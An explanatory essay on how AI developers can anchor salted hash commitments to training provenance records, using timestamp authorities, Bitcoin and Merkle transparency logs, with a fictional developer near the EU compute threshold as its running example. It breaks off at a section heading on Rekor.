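# Where to Anchor AI Provenance Commitments: Public Transparency Logs and Confidential Regulatory Filings

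## What a hash commitment is and how it can be abused

An AI model's provenance record is its developer's account of the data, code and computing power used to train the model, and of the resulting weights (the numbers that make up the finished model). Developers have good reason to keep this record secret, since a competitor could learn a lot from it. But a regulator, a court or a customer may need to rely on it years after training, and by then the developer may well wish it were different.

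The standard cryptographic tool for this situation is the commitment. The developer computes a short fingerprint of the record, gives the fingerprint away and keeps the record. When someone entitled to see the record asks for it, the developer hands it over, and that person recomputes the fingerprint and checks that it matches the original. QAgora's *Bit Commitment*, a reference page on a University of Edinburgh site, traces the idea to the computer scientist Manuel Blum's 1981 coin-flipping protocol.

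The fingerprint is of little use while only the developer holds it. Anchoring means placing it with someone else, so that others can check its date and content later. The two main places to anchor it are a public list that can only grow, like the ones that record website certificates, and the confidential files of a regulator. Whether a developer should use one, the other or both depends on what can go wrong with a fingerprint on its own.

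### A developer just under the threshold

Arden, a fictional developer, finishes training a model on 2 March. The model's provenance record lists its training compute as 9.2 × 10^24 operations. That is 0.8 × 10^24 operations, or 8%, below 10^25, the threshold above which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk and requires its developer to notify the European Commission. Omitting a single stage of training from the record could therefore determine whether the recorded total exceeds the threshold.

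Several parties want different things from this record. The regulator wants the compute figure and wants it to remain unchanged. A bank buying access to the model wants to know that it is getting the model in the record. A rival would like the compute total and the list of datasets, which together would reveal a good deal about Arden's costs and methods. The public, including people whose writing may be in the training data, has no general right to read the record but has an interest in whether Arden told everyone the same thing. Arden also has a legitimate interest in being able to show, in a dispute, that it did not rewrite the record after the fact.

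### From a hash to a commitment

A hash function takes a file of any length and returns a short string of fixed length, called the file's hash. The widely used SHA-256 returns 256 bits, or 64 characters in hexadecimal. The same file always gives the same hash. If one digit in Arden's record changes, from 9.2 to 9.3, the new hash bears no visible relation to the old one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown file from its hash except by guessing files and hashing them.

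Nobody knows a practical way to find a collision either. A collision is two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. Collisions must exist because there are more possible files than 256-bit strings, but a generic search for one takes around 2^128 hash computations. A machine performing 10^21 of them a second would need about ten billion years.

Someone can discover the value behind a plain hash by guessing if there are few possible values. Suppose Arden publishes the plain hash of its compute total, and the rival assumes that the total lies between 10^23 and 10^27 and that Arden reports it to three digits. Each power of ten contains 900 such values, from 1.00 to 9.99, so the four powers of ten in this range give 3,600 candidates. The rival can hash all of them on a laptop in a small fraction of a second and see which one matches. If the rival is unsure how Arden writes its numbers and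 has to try twenty formats, the 72,000 hashes still take less than a second.

A complete provenance record is much harder to guess than one number. But Arden may want to commit to each field separately, so that it can show the regulator the compute total without the list of datasets, and then others could try to guess each field on its own. A plain hash of a training dataset would let anyone test whether Arden had used an unmodified copy of a well-known public collection. A plain hash of the whole record would let anyone with a leaked copy confirm that it was genuine.

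The remedy is a salt, a long random number that Arden keeps secret and mixes into the record before hashing. QAgora gives the simplest form as commit(m, r) = H(m || r), where m is the message, r is the salt, H is the hash function, and || means joining end to end. With a 256-bit salt, the rival would have to try each of its 3,600 candidates with about 10^77 possible salts.

Working designs add a little structure. In *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) the commitment to a file is

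c = SHA-256(tag || s || h)

where h is the hash of the file, s is a 32-byte salt and the tag is a label. Because s and h have fixed lengths, nobody can later shift the boundary and pretend that the last few bytes of the salt were the start of the record. A label of this kind also stops people from passing off a hash that they computed for some other purpose as a commitment. To open the commitment, Arden hands over the file and the salt. The regulator hashes the file, puts the three pieces together, hashes again and checks that the result equals c. If Arden loses the salt, it can no longer open the commitment at all, and nothing in the mathematics distinguishes a lost salt from a refusal to produce one.

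A commitment must be binding and hiding. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) defines binding to mean that the committer cannot feasibly open the same commitment to two different messages, and hiding to mean that the commitment by itself reveals nothing about the message. The paper gives the example of an insurance company that passes an audit with one model and might then secretly serve its customers another. A binding commitment to the audited model lets customers check for this switch if the company also proves that each answer came from the committed model.

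The salted hash is binding because cheating on the opening is at least as hard as finding a collision. Suppose Arden could open c both as a record that gives 9.2 × 10^24 and as one that gives 1.1 × 10^25. Either the two files have the same h, which is a collision, or they have different values of h that lead to the same c, which is also a collision. Hiding needs a separate assumption, roughly that the output looks random to anyone who lacks the salt. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which applies commitments to the trade in training data, likewise attributes hiding to the random number and binding to collision resistance.

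In any commitment scheme, at least one of these two properties depends on some computation being too hard in practice. If a commitment hid the record even from someone with unlimited computing power, other records would have to fit the same commitment, and a developer with that much power could find one.

Relying on this is uncomfortable in December 2026, because Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI, disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The best public clue to what they found is an advisory from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that lists the algorithms organisations should look for in their systems. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from the list that 256-bit elliptic curves, which are used for digital signatures and for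 agreeing on secret keys, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. The examples in the list are all public-key methods of this sort and include no hash functions, so hash commitments seem to be fine.

However, the choice of commitment scheme matters more than it did. The binding of Pedersen commitments, a well-known alternative from 1993, relies on the discrete logarithm problem being hard, as does elliptic-curve cryptography. If someone can solve that problem on the curve used, a developer could open such a commitment to any value. Timestamp services and logs may also need to replace the signatures they put around a hash. A cautious developer might choose a longer hash than SHA-256. Conference slides by Stern (2026) list SHA-384 and SHA-512 as the hash functions in the NSA's quantum-resistant suite.

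### Backdating

A hash does not show when someone computed it. Suppose Arden wrote no provenance record in March, and the regulator asks for one in November. Arden writes it that week, picks the way of counting that yields 9.2 × 10^24, draws a salt, computes the commitment and enters 9 March in the date field. The opening is valid because the record matches the hash. The false date makes the figure more credible, since a figure written down before anyone asked is better evidence than one composed in reply to an inquiry.

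Putting the date inside the commitment does not help, because binding only stops Arden from changing the date later, not from entering a false one at the start. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* records two separate times, for this reason or a similar one. The committer includes its own timestamp in the commitment, and the server that receives the commitment adds its registration time in a signed receipt. The regulator can rely only on the registration time, since Arden could have made up its own timestamp, and only if the server's clock is accurate and its operator is honest.

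### Swapping

Binding stops Arden from opening one hash in two ways. It does not stop Arden from making two hashes. On 9 March Arden commits to two records, one that gives the compute as 9.2 × 10^24 and one that gives it as 1.1 × 10^25, each with its own salt. In November it opens whichever suits the occasion and never mentions the other. People have long played the same trick with sealed predictions, one envelope for each possible winner of an election. (A cruder version needs only one commitment at a time: Arden posts a hash on its own website and later overwrites it with another.)

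Hiding makes this attack easier. Both commitments look like random strings, so an outsider who sees them cannot tell that they concern the same model.

The regulator therefore needs a reliable count of the commitments that Arden has made about this model. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* has an optional feature that partly meets this need. A commitment can carry a stream name and a sequence number, and the server's receipt reports activity counts for the stream and for the committer's signing key. If the stream for Arden's model contains numbers 1 and 2, the regulator can ask to see both. I would not rely on this too heavily, because a developer could put its second record in another stream under another key, and the first stream would show no sign of it. Someone has to decide beforehand which stream and which key will be accepted for the model.

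A rule of one commitment per model would be too strict. Arden might find an arithmetic error in April, and an honest developer should file a correction. The earlier commitment only has to stay visible next to the later one.

### Split views

Arden can backdate or swap without help, but it needs the cooperation of whoever keeps the list of commitments to create a split view, unless it keeps the list itself. Suppose the keeper shows the regulator a version in which entry 5,017 is the hash of the record with 9.2 × 10^24. The bank has heard from Arden's sales staff about a bigger training run, so the keeper shows it a version in which entry 5,017 is the hash of the record with 1.1 × 10^25. Arden opens the matching record to each of them, and both checks succeed.

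Neither the regulator nor the bank sees anything odd. The only way to catch the trick is to compare what each received, and they may have no occasion to do so, particularly if each received its copy of the record in confidence. They could compare the hashes without breaching that confidence, since a salted hash reveals nothing about the record, but somebody has to think to compare them or build a system that does it routinely.

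### An unchanged record can still be false

Even if Arden's record existed on 9 March, is the only one, and has the same hash for everybody who checks, the training run may still have used 1.1 × 10^25 operations. Arden could have omitted a stage that took 1.8 × 10^24 operations from the record, and the hash would not reveal this because it can be computed from any record, true or false.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work that joins cryptography and AI, describes a limit of blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain jointly. A blockchain can guarantee that nobody has tampered with a record since its submission, but not that the record was true when submitted. If the record contained an error, the blockchain preserves it. The survey says that, for training data, a record of provenance is therefore not a proof of provenance. In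 its example from photography, someone displays an AI-generated image on a good monitor and photographs it with a camera that signs its pictures. The resulting file has valid credentials as an authentic photograph. The argument doesn't depend on the ledger being a blockchain, so it also applies to a transparency log or a regulator's filing system.

This distinction is easy to miss. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* limits its claim to the integrity of records, not the correctness of the training behind them. Yet it also describes the hash of a dataset as binding the trainer to "the exact dataset used", when strictly the hash binds the trainer to the dataset the trainer listed.

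Some techniques come closer to proof. In *ReplayAudit* (2026), a company that fine-tunes models for clients seals a salted record of every training step, and an auditor then reruns some steps chosen at random. If 1,000 out of 100,000 sealed steps would fail the check, an auditor who reruns 300 has about a 95% chance of hitting at least one of them, as long as the draw takes place after the sealing. Allen and colleagues argue that the randomness in most training makes it infeasible, even in principle, to verify a model's weights against the process that produced them. That seems too strong for a developer that records its random state at each step, as the *ReplayAudit* prototype does. But *ReplayAudit* concedes that a valid hash does not certify that a step was executed, or what happened before a checkpoint. Arden would use the second gap, because an auditor cannot draw a step from a stage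 that Arden never sealed.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data, are the other main route. In ZkAudit, a system Allen and colleagues describe, the developer commits to its dataset and weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can then ask further questions about the committed dataset and weights. The survey still lists which statements of this kind are feasible to prove for modern training runs as an open question. Trusted hardware that attests to what it ran needs less computation, but it has a recurring problem with side channels, which leak secrets through things like timing. Even a perfect proof covers only the statement that the developer set out to prove. If Arden's statement starts from weights that an earlier run produced, the total excludes the compute used in that run.

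So the regulator still needs evidence from outside the record, such as cloud invoices or data centre logs. Anchoring helps somewhat here, even when the anchored record is false. If an invoice for the missing 1.8 × 10^24 operations surfaces in November, Arden cannot produce a corrected record and claim that it dates from March.

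## Proving when a commitment was made

The regulator can hold Arden to a March record only if someone other than Arden can confirm that the commitment existed in March. Developers can arrange this in several ways, which differ in how many people would have to lie for a false date to be accepted and in how long the evidence lasts.

### Hashes on the developer's own website

The weakest arrangement is a list that the developer keeps itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes one for the security flaws that its Claude models find in open-source software. Details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers, so the company at first lists only a hash of each finding and a date. It reveals the project and the type of flaw once the disclosure window closes. On 2 November 2026 the list held 7,349 SHA-3-512 hashes. Anthropic notes that the "Date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the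 day it computed or first listed the hash.

Suppose an entry is dated 31 October and Anthropic publishes the details in February. An outsider can hash the details and compare the result with the hash in the entry. If the outsider saved that hash in November, a match shows that nobody has altered the details since then, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had them on 31 October. An outsider who has only the page can't rule out that the company computed the hash in January and gave it an October date. There is no sign that it has done so, and few companies would volunteer such an entry. But an early date could help in a dispute over who found a flaw first, which gives a company a reason to backdate, as some did with executives' share options.

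Outside copies limit how far an entry can be backdated. If the Internet Archive captured the page on 2 November, anyone who trusts the Archive knows that all 7,349 hashes existed by then. An entry marked 31 October can therefore be backdated by at most two days, but one marked 9 March could be backdated by almost eight months unless someone also captured the page in spring. A copy on an outsider's own laptop is proof only to that outsider, because anyone else would have to trust that nobody had edited it.

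Anthropic makes such copying easier. Each dated snapshot of the page includes a single hash of the structured data behind it; the 2 November snapshot was revision 40. The hash adds little if it exists only on the page, because the company could replace the data and the hash together. But anyone who saves revision 40's 128-character hash can later check every figure in that revision against the machine-readable record. Withdrawn entries also keep their hash and date, so there should still be a record of any finding that Anthropic drops. Readers can't verify that Anthropic follows this rule without outside copies.

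### Timestamp authorities

A timestamp authority is a service that signs a hash together with the current time. The usual protocol is RFC 3161, an internet standard that Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, set out. *FLSSM* (2025), a paper on secure storage for machine learning across many data owners, summarises the exchange. The client hashes its data D to get h = H(D) and sends h to the authority, which signs the pair:

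T = (h, time), σ = Sign(T)

The authority returns T and σ, which together form the token. Anyone with the authority's public key can check the token. In Arden's case, D would be the salted commitment.

The token shows that the commitment existed by the stated time, provided that the authority is honest. Arden needs only one accomplice to backdate a commitment. An authority that turns back its clock, or a thief who has copied its signing key, can give Arden a token in November dated 9 March. The signature will be valid, and there may be no public record that contradicts the date. Adams and colleagues suggest getting tokens from two authorities to protect against a stolen key. Arden would then also have to corrupt both authorities to get a false date.

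Frequent timestamp tokens are more convincing than a single one. *An open framework for archival, reproducible, and transparent science* (2025) recommends stamping research data during collection and stamping every saved version of the code. Others can then check the history even if the website that hosts the code lets its users rewrite it. If a developer did this throughout training, it could not invent the history afterward without a dishonest timestamping authority, because it would have had to start faking the records when training began, before knowing what anyone would ask.

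### Chained timestamps and a newspaper

In 1991 the cryptographers Stuart Haber and W. Scott Stornetta looked for a way to date documents that would not depend on the honesty of the service. Their main idea was to make every timestamp depend on all the earlier ones. In simplified form, the service computes for the nth commitment c_n

L_n = H(L_(n−1) || c_n)

and gives L_n to the client. To slip a new commitment in between entries 5,016 and 5,017, the service would have to change L for every later entry, and the clients already hold those values.

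Later versions hash all the commitments from a short interval into one value and chain only these values. In a mailing list post, May (1994) quotes the people behind the service as planning intervals of less than a minute.

A chain fixes the order of its entries but not their dates. If nobody outside the service had seen any of the chain, a dishonest service could compute the whole thing overnight and write any dates it liked. The solution was to print the current hash in a newspaper. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020), the company Surety has used this method since 1995, and photographs from 2018 show Haber with the hash in the New York Times.

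Suppose Arden's commitment enters the chain on Monday 9 March and the newspaper prints the latest hash the following Sunday. If Arden and the service conspire, they can backdate a record from Thursday to Monday, because the newspaper has not yet printed the hash. They cannot backdate a record made eight months later, in November, because its hash would have to lead to the value printed in March, and libraries hold copies of that newspaper.

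### Anchoring in Bitcoin

OpenTimestamps is a free protocol that uses the Bitcoin blockchain in place of the newspaper. The client sends its hash to a calendar server, which combines it with other clients' hashes into a single hash and puts that into a Bitcoin transaction. The client then receives a short list of hashes that connects its own to the block containing the transaction, and after that it no longer needs the calendar server.

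The provable date is that of the block, which may be later than the user would like. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) set out each step of its analysis in advance and stamped the plan with OpenTimestamps. The block preceded the first results for four steps but came 5 to 22 minutes after them for three others, and the authors acknowledge that only their own logs show that the plan came first in those three cases. The time on a block is also approximate, though an error of an hour or two hardly matters for a training record. The miner who produces the block sets the time, and other participants accept it if it is later than the median time of the previous eleven blocks and no more than two hours ahead of their own clocks.

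A dishonest calendar server can lose or delay a hash but cannot backdate it. To move a record from 9 November back to 9 March, someone would have to recompute about 35,000 blocks (245 days at 144 a day) and overtake a network that keeps adding new ones. That would take most of the world's Bitcoin mining power for months, and everyone with a copy of the old chain would notice. Backdating a record by colluding with a timestamp authority would be much easier.

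RFC 3161 tokens and OpenTimestamps work well together. In *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026), an experiment on how language models turn written theories into programs, every sealed file has an RFC 3161 token, and its hash also went to three OpenTimestamps calendar servers. Of the 76 OpenTimestamps proofs, 71 reached a Bitcoin block, 36 of them in three different blocks. For the other five, the evidence is the signed token.

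The timestamps in the same experiment, like any timestamps, cannot rule out that a dishonest experimenter queried the model on the side and left out the results. Accurate timestamps do not prevent swapping commitments either. Preventing it requires a list of all the commitments, and keeping that list is a separate job from dating them. Sigstore, the project behind the public log Rekor, now uses a separate timestamp service for the dates.

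### Showing that a record is not older than it claims

A timestamp shows the latest date on which a record could have been created. Sometimes the earliest date matters too, for example if a developer might present last year's safety tests as this year's. Kidnappers establish an earliest date when they photograph a hostage with the day's newspaper, since the picture cannot be older than the newspaper.

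The digital equivalent is to include a value that nobody could have known earlier. The US standards agency NIST has run a random beacon for this purpose, which publishes 512 random bits every minute. The hash of the latest Bitcoin block also works. If Arden copies the beacon value from 10:00 on 9 March into its record, and a timestamp authority signs the commitment at 10:20, then the record took its final form in those twenty minutes. The earlier limit could be false only if the beacon's operator gave Arden the value in advance. Some beacons are run jointly by several operators, so a certain number of them would have to collude to reveal a value early.

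However, Arden can paste the value into a document that it wrote in January. The value dates the work as well as the file only if it affects the work. In training, the natural place for the value is the random seed that determines the model's initial weights. Suppose Arden derives the seed from a beacon value of 5 January. If a verifier confirms that the initial weights follow from the seed and that the training steps continue from those weights, then the run started after 5 January and did not start from the weights of an earlier run. The second conclusion would be more useful to Arden's regulator because it rules out an omitted earlier stage.

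*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) lists "time or order constraints" among the ways to make fake training records harder to construct. A verifier could supply a value on which the outputs must depend, which would show that the outputs were produced after the value was supplied. The developer could also share intermediate results more often, which would show that they existed by the time they were shared. Another option is a verifiable delay function, a computation that takes a known minimum time no matter how many processors someone uses. The paper offers these as possibilities for further work and does not specify a schedule.

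### When during training to commit

Timing matters unusually much for a training record because a developer that already has the finished model can work backwards, looking for a false dataset or data order that seems to produce the model's weights. The developer can also tailor the record to the tests it expects. The order of events therefore often matters more than the date.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a system in which AI chips supply part of the evidence. At random moments, each chip's firmware copies the piece of the model in its memory and hashes it. The chip either stores the hash where only the firmware can write, or signs it, sends it to a server that the inspector trusts, and stays paused until the server confirms receipt. The developer separately hands over hashes of its training transcript (the settings, the ordered data and intermediate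 versions of the weights). It later reveals the transcript inside a trusted cluster, a set of isolated machines that both sides have agreed on, where the inspector can rerun parts of the training without taking any secrets away.

The delay between handing over the hashes and opening them favours the inspector, because the developer has to fix its transcript before it knows what the tests will be. Shavit compares this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which does not disclose all its methods of detecting nuclear activity. If Arden had handed over the full transcript after seeing the tests, it could have adjusted the transcript until it passed.

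In Shavit's example, each chip performs 10^15 operations a second and leaves one snapshot every ten days on average. At full speed, Arden's declared training would take about 106,000 chip-days and leave about 10,600 snapshots. The missing 1.8 × 10^24 operations would take another 21,000 chip-days and leave about 2,100 snapshots that match nothing in the transcript. An inspector who sees only a sample of the chips would find fewer unmatched snapshots, but could start asking questions after finding one.

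Shavit also suggests committing at the start of training. The firmware would log a hash of the settings and data before the first snapshot. At that point nobody knows which weights the run will produce, so the developer cannot choose false data to fit them.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, get much of this benefit without any clock or outside party. They require the developer to compute its random seed from the dataset:

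s = H(H(d_1) || H(d_2) || … || H(d_a) || r)

Here d_1 to d_a are the data items, and r is a 32-bit number that the developer may choose so it can repeat an experiment with different seeds. Public formulas turn s into the initial weights and the order in which the model sees the data. If one bit of the dataset changes, the order changes completely. The developer therefore had to settle on the dataset before training, because otherwise it could not have known the order.

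A verifier then checks whether the intermediate weights fit that order. This works because a language model retains data better just after training on it than it does later. Choi and colleagues tested the method mainly on GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, and estimated that the new checks take 1.3% as much compute as training.

The method establishes that the data came before the training, but not when the training took place. It also fails when the data does not exist beforehand, as in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) repeats this limitation, which is serious now that developers use so much reinforcement learning. If the data arrives in large batches, the developer can compute a new seed for each batch, but that does not help with data that the model produces during training.

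Scher and Thiergart (2024) combine many of these ideas in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Data centre operators would keep a registry of training transcripts, and chips would sign snapshots of the weights. They estimate that a registry is feasible within a year, but that logging on the chips would take one to five years. Until then, others would have to trust the operator about the dates in the registry, unless the operator sent the hashes to someone else.

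Several designs from 2026 use commitments mainly to support spot checks. In *OVIG* (2026), the company doing the training posts its hashes after training and before anyone draws the segments to check, so it cannot alter a segment after learning that an auditor will check it. For this purpose, a commitment made an hour before the draw works as well as one made months before.

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) requires the scientist to post a full description of the run to a ledger before training, and a hash of the checkpoints after each epoch (one pass through the data). The segments to check are then chosen using a value that does not exist until after the commitment, such as the hash of the next block. The ledger keeps every posted attempt, including rejected ones, which would also help against swapping. But Nguyen and colleagues tested models of 100,000 to 500,000 parameters.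 Large language models often go through most of their data only about once, so a hash per epoch could mean a single hash at the end. Arden would need to post hashes on a schedule set in days or training steps.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, show that much more frequent commitments are feasible. Their system adds a signed record to a hash chain at every training step, which slowed the training of a 2-billion-parameter model by at most 19%. The practical version assumes that the developer cannot tamper with the disguised signing program. The training ledger in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* uses a similar chain. It starts with a commitment to the list of documents, and its final summary includes the last hash of the chain.

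A hash chain that never leaves Arden's computers proves little about dates, because Arden could compute 100,000 hashes in less than a second. But if Arden sends the latest hash to a timestamp authority every day, a 90-day run yields 90 dated tokens at almost no cost. This seems like the obvious choice for any of these designs. Arden could still lie, but it would have to maintain a false record alongside the real training from the first day.

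### How long the evidence lasts

A dispute may arise ten years after training, when a signed token may no longer prove when a commitment was made. The certificate for an authority's key expires, and cryptographers may find a way to break the key. Anyone who works out the private key can then backdate a token, which casts doubt on genuine tokens too. Adams and colleagues therefore recommend stamping old tokens again from time to time. Each new stamp must be made before the old key is broken, because it shows that the token existed before anyone could have forged it.

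If Valsorda is right about elliptic curves, tokens that rely on them need a second anchor now. The cheapest suitable anchor is a hash chain or a Bitcoin block, because neither uses a signature to establish the date. Bitcoin payments do rely on an elliptic curve, and a break could do great damage to the currency, but the old blocks would remain on thousands of computers and would be no easier to recompute.

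Haber and Stornetta, in *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, say their scheme depends on one-way hash functions and the continued availability of certain hash values. The hash functions look safe for a long time. Even if someone finds a way to produce SHA-256 collisions in 2035, Arden cannot use it to swap out a file it committed to in 2026. Arden would need a second file that matches one particular hash, which takes around 2^256 attempts by brute force, far more than finding a collision between any two files. Publishing the hash in a newspaper helps keep it available.

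A timestamp service can close before its cryptography fails, even when a UN agency runs it. The World Intellectual Property Organization launched its timestamp service, WIPO PROOF, in May 2020 and stopped issuing tokens at the end of January 2022. If a date exists only in the issuer's database, it is lost when the issuer disappears. A signed token can still prove the date if the holder has kept the token, the issuer's certificates and proof that those certificates were valid when the token was issued.

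Arden also has to preserve the record and the salt byte for byte. If an archivist converts the record to a newer file format and discards the original, the hash will no longer match. *TimeMark* (2026), which proposes a way to embed the time in AI-generated text, lists format conversion as a weakness of existing provenance systems for plain text.

### What the law presumes

When May wrote about the chained timestamp service in 1994, its developers knew of no court that had tested it. Under Article 41 of the EU's eIDAS regulation, courts now presume that the date and time on a qualified timestamp are accurate and that the data has not changed since. A qualified timestamp must come from a provider that a national authority supervises. If Arden used one, the regulator or anyone else who doubted the date would have to disprove it. Courts cannot reject other electronic timestamps merely for being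 electronic or unqualified, but the party that relies on one has to persuade the court that it is accurate.

A 2024 amendment added electronic ledgers. Courts presume that the entries in a qualified ledger are intact and in their true chronological order, but not that the date and time of each entry are correct. One or more qualified providers must also create and manage the ledger, which excludes Bitcoin. Bitcoin is the hardest method to cheat but has the weaker legal position in Europe, so a developer has good reason to use a qualified authority as well.

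Courts have nevertheless accepted blockchain evidence. In March 2025 a court in Marseille found that the fashion house AZ Factory owned the copyright in two designs, relying partly on blockchain timestamps from 2021. In China, the Supreme People's Court's 2021 rules on online litigation allow a court to presume that data on a blockchain has not changed since its upload, if a technical check confirms the match and nobody produces evidence to the contrary. The other party can still argue that the data was false before the upload, in which case the court looks into where the data came from.

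## How a public append-only log holds an entry in place

A timestamp can show the regulator that Arden's commitment existed on 9 March, but not whether Arden made a second one the same day. To check that, the regulator needs a list of commitments that nobody, including its operator, can edit without being detected. The usual tool is a transparency log, which Valsorda describes as an append-only list that is the same for everyone, with efficient proofs that an entry is on it and that entries have only been added. The proofs rely on a Merkle tree, Ralph Merkle's late-1970s method of combining many hashes into one.

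### A tree of seven entries

Suppose a small log holds seven entries and Arden's commitment is the fifth. The operator hashes each entry, which gives h1 to h7, and then hashes neighbours together until a single hash remains:

h12 = H(h1 || h2), h34 = H(h3 || h4), h56 = H(h5 || h6)

h1234 = H(h12 || h34), h567 = H(h56 || h7)

R7 = H(h1234 || h567)

The digits in each name show which entries the hash covers. Entry 7 has no neighbour yet, so h7 skips a level. (Real logs also put one byte in front of everything they hash, 0 for an entry and 1 for a pair, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.) The operator signs the root hash, R7, together with the number of entries, and the signed statement is called a checkpoint.

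To prove that the checkpoint covers Arden's commitment, the operator gives the regulator an inclusion proof consisting of three hashes, h6, h7 and h1234. The regulator already has the commitment, so it can compute h5. It hashes h5 with h6 to get h56, hashes h56 with h7 to get h567, and then hashes h1234 with h567. If the result is R7, the commitment is in the log, because a false proof that led to the same R7 would require a collision. The regulator can check the proof without seeing any of the other six entries.

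Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A tree with 2^30 entries, or about 1.07 billion, needs 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, which is 960 bytes. Geomys' *Tuscolo CT log*, a status page for one set of certificate logs, lists a single log of about this size, with about 1.03 billion entries that take up roughly a terabyte. With the simple hash chain that Haber and Stornetta proposed, the regulator would need about 32 gigabytes to connect entry 5 to the billionth link, because the proof would include every commitment in between.

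### From four entries to seven

Now suppose the regulator saved a checkpoint back when the log had only four entries. Its root hash was R4 = H(h12 || h34), which is the same value as h1234. To show that the log has only grown since then, the operator supplies h567, and the regulator checks that

H(R4 || h567) = R7

This is a consistency proof, and here it needs just one hash because the first four entries fill the left half of the tree, which later entries never change. Most starting sizes need more. From three entries to seven, the proof has four hashes: h12, h3, h4 and h567. The regulator first checks that H(h12 || h3) gives the old root R3. It then combines the same h12 and h3 with h4 and h567 to rebuild R7. For a log with a billion entries, a consistency proof has at most 31 hashes.

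If the operator replaces entry 3 as a favour to another developer, the new entry has a different h3, which changes h34, then h1234, then R7. transparency.dev's introductory guide, *Verifiable data structures*, describes this as a change that cascades up every level to the tree head. The roots for sizes 3, 4, 5 and 6 would also have been different, as will the root of every future checkpoint. Anyone who kept an old checkpoint can catch the operator, who cannot prove that the new tree extends the old one without finding a hash collision. Arden might also notice, even if it has never looked at entry 3, because its own inclusion proof contains the old h1234.

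All of this depends on people keeping old checkpoints. If nobody did, the operator could rebuild the whole tree undetected, just as a dishonest timestamp service could recompute a chain that no newspaper had printed. The proofs alone also don't stop an operator from running two trees and showing them to different people.

### Certificate Transparency and its promise

The largest transparency logs hold website certificates, which are files in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular website. In August 2011 someone used a false certificate for google.com to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. Laurie's *Certificate Transparency* recounts that it came from DigiNotar, a Dutch authority that had known of a breach in its systems for more than a month. Investigators found at least 531 fraudulent certificates, but the full number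 may never be known because DigiNotar did not have records of all of them.

Google responded with Certificate Transparency, under which certificate authorities record the certificates they issue in public logs. Website owners, or services acting for them, can then check the logs for certificates the owners never requested. The authority normally submits a precertificate to the log before finalizing the certificate. The precertificate contains everything the final certificate will contain except the evidence of logging. Google's *Transparent Logging* explains that the authority wants to include that evidence in the certificate, but adding it to a certificate that was already logged would change the file, so it would no longer match the one in the log.

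The log returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), a signed promise to add the certificate to the tree within a set time, rather than an inclusion proof. Chrome allows at most 24 hours. Authorities issue certificates in seconds, but if a log published one new root a day, a website would wait 12 hours on average for its proof. With an SCT, the authority can issue the certificate immediately, and the browser just checks the log's signature on the SCT.

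Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, objects to this in Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023). A dishonest log can sign a promise to include a certificate and then leave it out. The browser accepts the certificate, and the website's owner never sees it in the log. When Rescorla wrote, Chrome required promises from two logs for certificates valid up to 180 days and from three for longer ones. Hiding a false certificate therefore took a dishonest authority and at least two dishonest logs, which is much harder than corrupting one authority. But users still have to trust the logs, which the tree was supposed to make unnecessary. Rescorla concludes that the system mostly works as a countersignature scheme and could have been built without the tree.

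The browser could ask for an inclusion proof afterwards, but the request would reveal to the log which website the user was visiting. After the essay appeared, Emily Stark of Chrome pointed out that Chrome does check a small sample of connections. With default settings, it asks Google whether it has a record of a particular SCT, without revealing which SCT in a group it is checking. If Google should have a record and does not, the browser uploads the certificate and the name of the website. Rescorla added this to the essay and withdrew the statement that the system had "more or less given up on public verifiability", calling it "fairly limited" instead. Two remaining objections seem right: Chrome catches a missing certificate only after a user has accepted it, and everyone has to rely on Google to catch it. Still, sampling deters log operators, because they would lose the business if even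 one such certificate came to light.

The delay is also shrinking. Geomys, Valsorda's company, promises to add certificates to its test log within 60 seconds. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien et al., 2026) proposes certificates with public logging built in, partly because post-quantum signatures are so large that including several in each certificate would be a burden.

Arden's regulator should insist on an inclusion proof and has no reason to accept a promise instead. Nobody is waiting for a web page to load, so it makes no difference whether the evidence takes five seconds or a day to arrive.

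### Why certificate logs do not take training hashes

These logs are large and many people watch them, but they accept only certificates, so Arden can't put its commitment in them. The current standard from the IETF, the body that writes the internet's technical standards, provides for submitting certificates and precertificates. Each log also requires a chain of signatures leading back to an authority it recognises, because without some such rule anyone could fill the log with junk.

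Arden could get around this by obtaining a certificate for a domain name that contains the commitment, and the authority would do the logging. The hash has 64 characters and each part of a domain name can have at most 63, so Arden would have to split the hash across two parts.

These logs, however, are built to be temporary. Each one covers certificates that expire in a particular period, and browsers stop relying on it once that period has passed. McPherrin (2026), in *Upcoming Let's Encrypt CT Log Changes*, announced in January that the certificate authority Let's Encrypt was shutting down one set of its 2025 logs and would make two others read-only. Valsorda (2026), in *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2*, describes a gentler procedure in which a log stops accepting entries a week after its period ends and a copy goes to the Internet Archive. A commitment in such a log could still be useful in ten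 years if Arden had kept the proof and somebody had kept the checkpoint, but it would be odd to rely on a workaround when there is a log that accepts hashes openly.

### Arden's commitment in Rekor

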